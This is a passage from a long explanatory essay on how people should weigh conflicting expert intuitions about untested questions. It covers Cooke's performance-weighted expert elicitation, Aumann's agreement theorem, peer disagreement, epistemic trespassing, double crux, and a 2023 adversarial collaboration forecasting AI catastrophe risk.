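An onlooker may suspect something similar of people whose salary depends on a particular answer, or whose friends would be shocked if they changed their minds. Hanson warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few weak signs of bias. He thinks the wish to hold respectable opinions distorts the consensus only modestly on average, so it usually justifies only modest disagreement. In the worked example, a modest bias would move the specialist down a row or two in the table.

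### Cooke's method

So far the onlooker has had to guess how reliable each person is. Cooke devised a way to measure reliability, usually called the classical model, which Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*. An analyst asks each expert two sets of questions. The target questions are those the analyst needs answered but cannot answer by other means. The test questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will, but the experts do not.

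For each quantity, an expert gives three figures: a low one that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. The range from low to high should therefore contain the truth nine times in ten. If the truth falls outside her range on three of ten test questions, she may just have been unlucky, since an expert whose percentages were correct would do at least that badly 7% of the time. That chance drops to 1% for four misses and 0.2% for five. Cooke uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score, though the full version also checks how often the truth falls on each side of her middle figure.

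An expert could easily be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The analyst usually gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff, and weights the others by the product of their two scores. Accuracy scores on a panel often differ by factors of thousands or more, while scores for narrowness typically differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

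John Rothlisberger and colleagues used the method to estimate how much damage invasive species brought by ocean-going ships do in the US Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions about matters such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two billionths, and only two experts received any weight. A plain average of all nine forecasts scored 0.044 for accuracy, while the weighted combination scored 0.93. Both gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the plain average's ranges were 34% wider.

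All nine had impressive qualifications, so their colleagues could hardly have picked out the best two by reputation. Colson and Cooke cite Mark Burgman and colleagues, who reviewed six expert panels and found that experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance on the questions. The people on such panels are all experienced, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would compare with beginners. But it does suggest that, among established experts, an onlooker should not give extra weight to the one with the longest career.

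### How well the weights work

The weighted combination's 0.93 overstates the method's performance, because the same 13 questions were used to set the weights and to grade the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reported a stricter test. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions, graded the combination on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

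*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. The advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. Equal weights had the higher average accuracy score on the questions held back for grading, at 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights.

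They also tested whether some experts had just been lucky. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should rank in the top 5% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts who did well on some questions evidently tended to do well on others from the same study, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might account for the differences in about one panel in five.

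Asking experts for ranges also helped. Many people who consult experts just average their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from doing this was 1.46 times as large as the error from combining the experts' full forecasts with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as the error from weighting those forecasts by performance. Most of the improvement in single best guesses therefore came from having experts state their uncertainty, which an onlooker can ask for even without test questions.

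Critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify unequal weights. Cooke replied to two of them, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Many practitioners have stayed cautious. According to *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of studies in health economics, the researchers in most of the studies saw too little justification for unequal weights or no clear way to set them.

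Some early tests were also less favourable. Robert Clemen held back one test question at a time and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a larger set of 40. Colson and Cooke object that holding back single questions is biased against performance weights. In their example, a coin lands heads and tails equally often, but one expert says it lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. On the full record, the two experts get equal weight. If an analyst holds back one tail, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, and the first expert's weight rises to four times the second's. The combined forecast then gives heads a probability of 68%, although the held-back toss is a tail. Holding back a head causes the opposite error.

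The objection seems sound, and the later tests reduce the problem by holding back several questions at once. But Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the two largest favourable analyses described here, so a test of similar size by people with no stake in the method would be very useful.

### When no test question resembles the target

Each of these tests used some questions from a panel's field to predict performance on others from the same field. In Hogarth's terms, the learning and target settings were about as close as they could be. Analysts have hardly ever been able to check answers to the target questions themselves. According to Colson and Cooke, someone later collected the true answers in only 2 of the first 45 studies, and in none of the 33 that followed. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the target questions if something particular to the test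 questions caused the differences between experts. Their shuffling test makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a lasting skill at one kind of question might not help with another.

The Great Lakes study shows how much test questions can differ from target questions. The test questions were about ordinary statistics for 2006, but some of the target questions were about how the lakes would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species, which nobody will ever observe. The two experts who did best on fish catches may also have understood those hypothetical lakes best, but their scores are only indirect evidence of that.

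Test questions further from the subject in dispute can be worthless. Colson and Cooke advise against asking experts general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better on such questions than other people, and their answers do not predict how well they will do in their own field. Quizzing the parties to the AGI dispute on capital cities would likewise produce scores with no bearing on the dispute.

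Testing an expert on questions similar to the target question may still reveal overconfidence. In his 2025 study, Cooke found that whether the truth fell outside an expert's range depended more on the expert than on the question. Someone whose ranges are too narrow on ten questions in her field is therefore likely to be too sure of herself on an eleventh, and an onlooker might reasonably discount her certainty on a more unusual question as well. The test would not show whether her middle figure for that question was too high or too low, because Cooke found that this depended more on the question than on the expert.

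Without a good test question, the onlooker has no measured percentages and must estimate how far the specialist's reliability carries over. Colson and Cooke think expert judgment works best for quantities that someone could measure in principle, such as how toxic a new substance is to people, which experts can estimate by starting from tests on other species. They place questions such as how a god would behave at the other extreme, because no field has relevant expertise on them. Most untested questions are somewhere in between, and the nearer they are to the second extreme, the closer every intuition's ratio should be to 1.

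### Acting without settling the dispute

An onlooker may have to decide what to do before she knows whom to believe. Suppose the danger, if real, will cause a loss of 10, and a precaution that costs 1 would halve that loss. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the precaution saves 5*p* on average, so it is worth buying when 5*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 20%.

In the worked example, the probability of danger was 27% if the specialist's experience carried over and 55% if it barely did. Both are above the 20% threshold for taking the precaution, so the onlooker should take it either way, even if she thinks the specialist is probably right. If the precaution cost 2, the threshold would be 40%, and she would then have to work out how far the specialist's experience applies.

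This works only if the parties report what they believe and leave the onlooker to weigh the stakes. A newcomer who is worried about missing a real danger may say "yes" whenever there is any doubt. If he says it in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 80% of cases where it isn't, his "yes" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. An onlooker who treats the ratio as 1.5 and then adds the stakes to her own calculation counts them twice.

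### Invented stakes

Anyone who wants a precaution can make the calculation favour it by claiming a bigger loss. If the loss would be 10 million instead of 10, a precaution that costs 1 and halves the loss is worth taking at any probability above one in five million, and hardly anyone can be sure that a danger is less likely than that. Yudkowsky described an extreme version in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. Goertzel had a milder version of this complaint about the argument he remembered from Rutgers, which concluded that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high.

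One reply is that the probability should fall as the claimed stakes rise. Adding zeros to a threat takes no effort, so a liar would name a huge number as readily as an honest person, and naming it is no evidence that it is true. Hanson also suggests that very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt it in proportion to that number. This removes the problem if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes grow, but nobody has shown that it always does.

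Another reply is that people can invent stakes on both sides. Someone else can claim, with equally little evidence, that the precaution will cause a loss of 10 million, perhaps by delaying a cure for some future plague. If neither claim is better supported than the other, they cancel out, and the onlooker is left with the losses for which there is some evidence.

Refusing to act on any small probability would rule out sensible precautions, even though it would be a simpler rule. A homeowner is wise to buy fire insurance, for example, even though the house has only a small chance of burning down in a given year. The difference is that insurers have records of how often houses burn and what it costs to rebuild them. In the example with a loss of 10, the precaution did not depend on a tiny probability, since it was worth taking only if the chance of the loss was more than one in five.

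In the AGI dispute, Muehlhauser listed the possibility that AGI would end human existence among the points on which he and Goertzel agreed. They disagreed more about how much people would lose by taking precautions. If nobody may build AGI until someone has something close to a proof that it is safe, the delay might last decades, and a person with Goertzel's intuition would count everything a benevolent AGI could have done for people in that time as part of the loss.

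## How far should each side give way to the other?

Unlike an onlooker, each party has an intuition of their own to give up. Each also knows that the other, who may have far more experience or far less, feels just as sure of the opposite answer. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people in this position cannot go on disagreeing once each is fully aware of the other's opinion, if they reason perfectly and have the same starting assumptions.

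### Aumann's theorem

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Both people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- They have a common prior, meaning that they would believe the same thing if they had the same information.
- Their opinions are common knowledge. Each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose John estimates that the car is five years old, Mary estimates three, and this is common knowledge. Across all the situations in which exactly this would be common knowledge, John's view of the car and his knowledge of cars may vary, but his estimate is always five. So if he knew only that he was in one of these situations, he would still say five. By the same reasoning, Mary would still say three. But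 they would then have the same information and the same prior, so they would have to give the same answer. Their estimates therefore cannot differ if they are common knowledge.

The theorem does not require both sides to move equally far. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is short-sighted, both should give her estimate more weight. In the onlooker's example, the specialist's evidence supported a 20% probability of danger and the newcomer's supported 60%. If they pooled their evidence, both would arrive at 27%, so the newcomer would move 33 points and the specialist 7. If the specialist's experience barely carried over, her evidence would support 45% instead. They would then meet at 55%, and she would move further than the newcomer.

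### Are lasting disagreements honest?

Later work relaxed most of Aumann's assumptions. According to Cowen and Hanson, his result still holds if the two people are slightly unsure that they heard each other correctly, and if they have many biases but some rational part of each mind tries to correct for them. The theory also makes an easily checked prediction. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary replies that it is three, she should be unable to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three, but in real conversations she could safely predict that it will be above.

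The common prior matters much more, because people with different priors can disagree for ever. Theorists do not agree on which differences in priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson instead ask whether disagreements are honest. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break standards of rationality that they apply to others. They suspect that most people start out believing, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People criticise such beliefs in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. They think the root cause is that people want things besides truth from their beliefs, such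 as self-confidence, and that self-deception keeps them from noticing.

Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation about people who seek only the truth and do not favour themselves. If one in 10,000 of the world's two million academics were like this, and each academic had 1,000 long conversations, about ten pairs of them should have found each other and stopped disagreeing. They know of no such pair, but ten pairs among two million people would be easy to miss. Academics who accept the theorem also still disagree with one another, which is stronger evidence. Cowen and Hanson thank Yudkowsky for his comments on their paper, and four years later he and Hanson debated self-improving AI at length without reaching agreement.

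### Evidence that nobody can hand over

Forgotten evidence can be an obstacle to applying the theorem, even though John's estimate reflects everything he knows, including what he can't list. A carpenter who has forgotten nearly every plank she handled can still pass on what she learned from them by saying that this one will break. But her listener can only work out how strong her evidence is if he knows how she turned it into an opinion. The theorem assumes that he does, because it assumes he knows her prior and knows that she updated correctly.

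In a 2009 LessWrong post, Kaj Sotala described a dispute with a friend in which neither side could know this. Sotala felt that people can eventually understand most things well enough to build a general model, and that adapting the model to special cases is then fairly mechanical. His friend felt that some things are too complex for this, and that adapting a model to each new case takes almost as much work as building it did. They had argued in circles before Sotala realised that each intuition came from many years of cases, most of which they had forgotten. He guessed that summarising the evidence for just one intuition would take at least a hundred pages.

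A commenter asked how people who can't recall their evidence could check that their past selves had updated correctly. Sotala himself thought two people might have seen the same evidence in a different order and drawn opposite lessons from it. This could not happen to two perfect Bayesians with the same prior. When it happens to real people, their opinions differ for reasons unrelated to information, and there is no particular reason to expect the average of those opinions to be right.

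People who exchange only opinions can also agree too soon. Suppose John and Mary each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and want to know whether the two coins match. Each says the probability is 50%. They agree at once, as the theorem requires, although together they have enough information to be certain. Two people with strong intuitions may likewise compromise without learning what the other noticed.

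### Equal weight, total evidence and independence

Philosophers have concentrated on disagreements between epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to judge a question correctly. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Adam Elga calls this the equal weight view. He argues that someone who favoured their own answer every time would, after enough disagreements, conclude that they were better at arithmetic, with no evidence except that they had disagreed.

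Elga's rule also covers people who are not peers. Each party should ask how likely they would have thought it, before working on the question, that they would be the one who was right if the two of them disagreed. Suppose that a harbour pilot correctly judges whether a channel is safe 90% of the time, that a passenger does so 55% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the pilot is right is

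(0.9 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55) = 0.88.

The passenger should therefore more or less adopt her answer. If she is right only 60% of the time in uncharted channels, the result is 0.55, and both should be nearly undecided.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose this evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both move to 50%, as if they had reasoned equally well. On Kelly's total evidence view, both the original evidence and the peer's disagreement count, so the person who read the evidence correctly should move less.

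One reply distinguishes a reasonable response from a reasonable belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, although he has long owned noisy pets. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. He has responded correctly to the search, but his belief is still irrational. Similarly, the careless peer who moves from 80% to 50% may have responded well to the disagreement and still hold an unreasonable opinion. The reply works less well for the careful peer, who has moved away from what the evidence supported.

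Kelly may be right that a specialist whose experience really does support her intuition is entitled to keep more of it. But this may be of little help with untested questions, because specialists can feel entitled to their intuitions when they aren't, as Kahneman did when he assessed officer candidates.

The parties also have to decide whether they are peers. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a man is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly. Yet he also thinks that if she denied it, there would be a more than 95% chance that she was the one in error. If people could always reason like this, nobody would ever have to change their mind over a disagreement. Christensen therefore wants each person to judge the other's reliability on grounds independent of their own reasoning about the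 disputed question. By this standard, a specialist who thinks something is dangerous can't dismiss a newcomer because she thinks it is harmless.

Elga pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too. If they set all of those aside, they may have no way to tell whether they are peers. Goertzel and Muehlhauser had some of this difficulty because they also disagreed about whether an intelligent machine would keep an absurd goal. They could still compare their records on other questions and how long each had thought about this one. Experience is only part of such a comparison. The encyclopedia lists eight factors that affect how likely someone is to be right, including time spent, attention and bias, and a newcomer may do better on some of them.

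### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A newcomer looking for independent grounds is much like a juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice could use, some of which are much weaker when the question is untested.

| Evidence | What remains of it when the question is untested |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | How well each expert answers the other |
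| Agreement from other experts | Little, unless they think independently |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Evidence that the expert has mastered the field as it stands |
| Interests and biases | Nearly all of it |
| Track records | Records on similar questions only |

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true. But he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. On an untested question, an expert can also win the exchange without knowing anything about the outcome.

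Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a follower's agreement, because the follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. A follower's agreement is evidence only if she would be more likely to agree with the guru when he is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's choice of guru might be informative, for instance, if she had compared several before choosing this one. That would be a reason to trust the guru a little more, but her agreement on each new question would still add nothing.

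Evidence of bias remains the most usable kind on an untested question, because a novice can collect it without knowing the answer. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap may not all be due to bias, since companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs. In the AGI dispute, both men had something at stake, since each ran an organisation that worked on the question.

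Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't. On an untested question, a novice loses most of this evidence, because only records on other questions remain.

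### Whose field is it?

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers tested the claim and found it was false. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls people like Pauling trespassers, meaning experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. He thinks trespassing is very common, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what killed the dinosaurs, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four fields.

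Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that the evidence from her own field already settles the question, or that her skills carry over. He thinks people are rarely in a position to accept any of them. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. In another study, experimenters put a trick question among ordinary maths problems: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the children gave a number, applying familiar arithmetic to a question that looked like the others but that arithmetic could not answer.

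Ballantyne says that a classically trained pianist who claims to play jazz should sit down and play some. Nobody can yet demonstrate their skill this way on an untested question. Whether an AGI would stay benevolent, for example, depends partly on how programmers build it. It also depends on how upbringing shapes a mind, which is a question for psychologists, and on how goals change under pressure, which biologists and economists may know more about. So programmers who answer confidently are trespassing on other fields too, even though the question seems to be about programs.

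In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger Noah Smith reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. His question is a good one when no field has answered anything similar, because people could then claim a question as theirs just by having worked near it. But Ballantyne objects to confident answers from people outside their field, not to their looking into the question, and he suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions. He suggests that they work with someone from the other field, who can say whether an idea sounds right to them. So an untested question may belong to several fields, and experts from each should be less confident about it than about their usual work.

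### Sotala's circle

Sotala found that he and his friend would have to settle their disagreement before they could decide whose expertise to trust on it. His intuition rested largely on mathematics and computer science, while she had appealed to examples from medicine and biology. He was inclined to think his subjects were more relevant, because they study, in principle, all the ways anyone could model anything, while doctors know what has worked in their own field. But he noticed that general methods are more relevant only if people can easily adapt them to complicated cases, and he and his friend disagreed about whether people can.

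His friend could have reasoned in the same circle. If she was right, doctors had learned from experience what mathematicians tend to overlook. That made her examples better evidence, which in turn made it more likely that she was right. The AGI dispute has the same circle. Goertzel's years of building AI are highly relevant if an AGI will resemble the programs he worked on, but much less relevant if it will be a new kind of thing.

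They could get past this by asking how likely each was to have their intuition if it was wrong. Mathematicians work mostly on problems that somebody has managed to state precisely, so they might well come to feel that models adapt easily even if most of the world is hard to model. A doctor who spends her days with patients who don't fit the textbook might come to feel the opposite, even if most things are easier to model than patients. If so, each intuition is good evidence about the field it came from but poor evidence about most other things. Neither person then has much reason to give way to the other, and both should be less sure.

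Sotala could also compare himself with his friend using their earlier disagreements, which did not depend on the disputed question. He thought she had probably been right more often, so he lowered his confidence. Their record was hard to judge, because after three hours of debate they usually found that they had not disagreed much in the first place. He also outlined a slow procedure for working through such a dispute.

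### Caplan's question

Bryan Caplan, an economist, has a quicker method for arguments with people who know more than he does. As he explained on Econlib (2008), he grants that his opponent has seen a lot of evidence that he hasn't, then asks the opponent what Caplan would conclude if he had seen it all. By his account, about nine times in ten the opponent admits that Caplan would still disagree, and he keeps his opinion. When a friend he trusts insists that the evidence would change his mind, he adjusts his belief at once. Now and then he asks to see the evidence, to check whether he reacts as predicted.

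The question helps test whether Caplan and his opponent disagree because she knows more. If she admits that the evidence would not change his mind, then her greater knowledge is not the main reason. They may have different values or priors, or one of them may be stubborn. Caplan expects that reading the research would give him a more sophisticated version of his present view. That could mean his view is sound, or that he would read the research with his mind already made up. He also says, partly as a joke, that his prior is special, which is the attitude Cowen and Hanson complain about.

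A reader replied that he would expect to persuade Caplan whenever he felt sure of his own conclusion. The answer would then partly measure the opponent's confidence. A worse problem arises when the opponent relies on experience. The doctor who spread typhoid with his fingers could have sincerely said that anyone who had seen his patients would agree with him. He would probably have been right, but his answer would have shown only that his experience was persuasive, because it would have misled them too.

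On an untested question it is therefore better to ask what someone would conclude if they knew what the expert has seen, how she came to see it, and what she had no chance to see. Anyone who heard that the doctor did not wash his hands could have spotted the problem without visiting the ward. It also helps to know what other people with the same experience think. If they disagree, the experience alone does not lead to the answer.

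### What each party owes the other

Experienced people can't recount twenty years of cases, but they can say what kinds of cases they saw and how often they learned the outcome. They should also explain why they expect the new case to be similar, so the other side has something to examine besides their confidence. In *On Disagreement, Again*, Hanson imagines a specialist who knows nearly as much about a topic as anyone alive but has no way to prove it. He thinks she can disagree with general opinion more freely than most people. But she should test her views as quickly and rigorously as she can, and she can't yet expect others to credit her for what she knows.

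A newcomer should defer to the specialist wherever she has been able to check her judgments. If he thinks her experience does not cover the new case, he should say what is different about it. Specialists are often wrong about something, but that alone is no reason to think they are wrong here. He can also try one of Hanson's tests and ask whether he usually defers to people who seem smarter and better informed than he is. If he hardly ever does, his refusal this time probably has little to do with this specialist's limits.

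When intuitions about an untested question conflict, the less experienced person should defer on the parts that the other's experience covers. On the rest, the more experienced person should say what her judgement is based on and where she has used that method before. For example, a passenger on a ship entering an uncharted channel should take the pilot's word for how the ship handles and how strong the tide is. The pilot should tell him that she is judging the depth by the colour of the water, and that she has only done this over sand.

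## How can an intuition be turned into something that can be checked?

The pilot and the passenger can only repeat how sure they are until she says that she is judging depth by the colour of the water, which gives him something to check. A sailor can row a little way into the channel and measure the depth in a few places with a weighted line. Before each measurement, the pilot writes down the depth she expects. If she is right, her eye for colour probably works in this water too.

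Many experts can't name their cues, however, and two people who disagree often can't say what result would change their minds.

### Drawing out the cues behind an intuition

The nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies before blood tests detected them could not explain how they knew. Asking them for their reasons would not have been enough. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect people to explain their own decisions accurately. They cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who in 1977 described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason.

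Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked the nurses about particular babies instead. Their method belongs to a family of semi-structured interviews called cognitive task analysis. An interview of this kind usually goes as follows:

1. The nurse picks a real case in which her judgment made a difference.
2. She tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer draws up a timeline with her.
3. They return to each moment when her view of the baby changed. The interviewer asks what she saw, heard or felt, and what she expected to happen next.
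4. The interviewer asks what a new nurse would have missed, and what different sign would have changed her mind.

The interviewer then compares different nurses' stories and looks for recurring cues. Crandall and Gamblian later turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely through the profession. Training also allows a stricter check, since cues that carry real information should help beginners spot infections sooner.

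An interview produces a list of possible cues, but it can't show how reliable they are. People remember striking cases, especially the ones they got right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 babies have an infection, and grey skin appears in 15 of those 20 and in 98 of the 980 healthy babies. A nurse may remember the 15 and forget the 98. Greyness is still a useful sign, because it raises the chance of infection from 2% to about 13% (15 of 113), but most grey babies are well. To find this out, someone has to record every baby's skin colour and whether the baby had an infection, then count the cases.

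The method also requires past cases, and an untested question has none. An interviewer can still ask which experiences make an answer feel right. Suppose Muehlhauser had asked Goertzel this about his intuition on a well-raised AGI. If Goertzel had described children he knew, they could have discussed whether a program learns values as a child does. If he had described his own programs, they could have looked at what those programs did.

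### Finding out what the other side thinks

Two parties can argue for a long time about a view that neither holds. In the comments on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, one commenter pointed out that a popular comment had misread Goertzel as believing that any AGI would be friendly, rather than only a well-raised one. The same commenter suggested a translator, a third person who understands one side's intuitions and can explain them in words the other side will follow.

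People tend to overestimate how well they have explained themselves. For her 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while others guessed the songs. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, thought listeners would name the song half the time, but listeners did so only about one time in 40.

It also helps to find out what kind of claim the parties disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. If two people mean different things by "intelligence", they should agree on a definition before they design an experiment.

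Sotala and his friend had to do much the same with their quarrel about whether people can model complex things. For disputes that matter enough to justify the effort, he outlined this procedure:

1. Both people accept that each intuition probably has a good deal of truth in it, so the question is how widely each applies.
2. Each puts a number on how likely their own intuition is to be the more correct one, then lowers it because the other person has also had years of evidence.
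3. For a few weeks, each collects evidence for both sides.
4. Each looks at half of the cases through the other's intuition first, and at the other half through their own first.
5. They write down their reasoning, exchange it at regular intervals and talk it through.

The fourth step is needed because people interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe. Sotala feared that if he and his friend just read each other's evidence, both would become more certain of their own views. A weakness of the procedure is that the two people choose the cases themselves. Sotala and his friend could have avoided this in their dispute about models by using every model in one year's issues of a medical journal.

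Sotala was not sure how well the procedure would work, and he and his friend decided to wait and see whose intuition did better instead of trying it. But once he had put the two intuitions into words, the friends traced at least five disagreements back to those intuitions and understood each other better, though they still did not agree.

### Double crux

A quicker method, double crux, comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that has run workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, who worked there, published a description of it in 2016. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a crux for both people in a disagreement, where one believes the claim and the other doesn't.

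Suppose a shopkeeper and his neighbour disagree about closing the high street to cars. They first make the question specific, such as by considering only Saturdays. Each then lists the claims that would change their mind, and they look for a claim on both lists, called a double crux. If he opposes the plan because he thinks trade would fall, and she supports it because she thinks trade would rise, the effect on trade is a double crux. They can test it by closing the street for a few Saturdays and counting the takings. But if she mainly wants children to be able to cross safely, poor takings won't change her mind, and they have to keep looking.

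Double crux works best for opinions that rest on one or two claims. An intuition built from thousands of small experiences may not rest on any single claim, and a person who is asked for one may offer a claim that sounds right but wouldn't change their mind if it turned out to be false. The method has spread mostly through workshops, and there seems to be no controlled study of whether pairs who use it agree more often than pairs who just talk.

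### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists have a more formal version, in which opponents design a test together. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post, credits Kahneman with the term "adversarial collaboration". The two sides usually proceed in this order, often with a neutral umpire:

1. Each side describes the other's view in a way that the other accepts as fair.
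2. They agree on a test and on how to measure the result.
3. Before anyone collects data, they agree on which results would count for which side.
4. They run the test and publish the result together.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues stress the second step in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, where they define adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Designing a test together often forces people to say what they mean. For instance, two studies in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), with 6,181 American participants in total, tested rival claims about whether people on one side of politics hold their beliefs more rigidly. "Rigid" can mean many things, but the collaborators settled on changing one's beliefs less in response to evidence, which they could measure.

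Adversarial collaboration seldom converts either side to the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether such a project had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar in the last group said the studies had shown when a collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. When two intuitions are each partly right, that may be the most useful result. However, these scholars had all agreed to work with an opponent, so they were probably more open-minded than most.

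Kahneman and Klein's joint paper was a collaboration of this kind, but without a new experiment. They found that their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts exposed, while Klein enjoyed hearing about cases in which bureaucratic procedures failed, and each worked mainly with colleagues who shared his attitude. But their subject had decades of experiments behind it, and people who disagree about an untested question have much less evidence to use.

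### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried adversarial collaboration on such a question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people examined whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

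Eleven participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting world events over short periods, and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

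The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. The table shows their estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
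|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

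Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The researchers concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, but the result counts against the hope that people with opposed intuitions about AI would agree if they listened to each other for long enough.

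### How much one crux could settle

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI also considered some that AI experts had proposed in a separate project, Conditional Trees. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these questions and about an hour on each of four. They gave the probability that the answer would be yes and a conditional forecast, the probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes. FRI could then work out the probability of catastrophe if the answer is no, because a person's current estimate of catastrophe has to be the average of these two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is.

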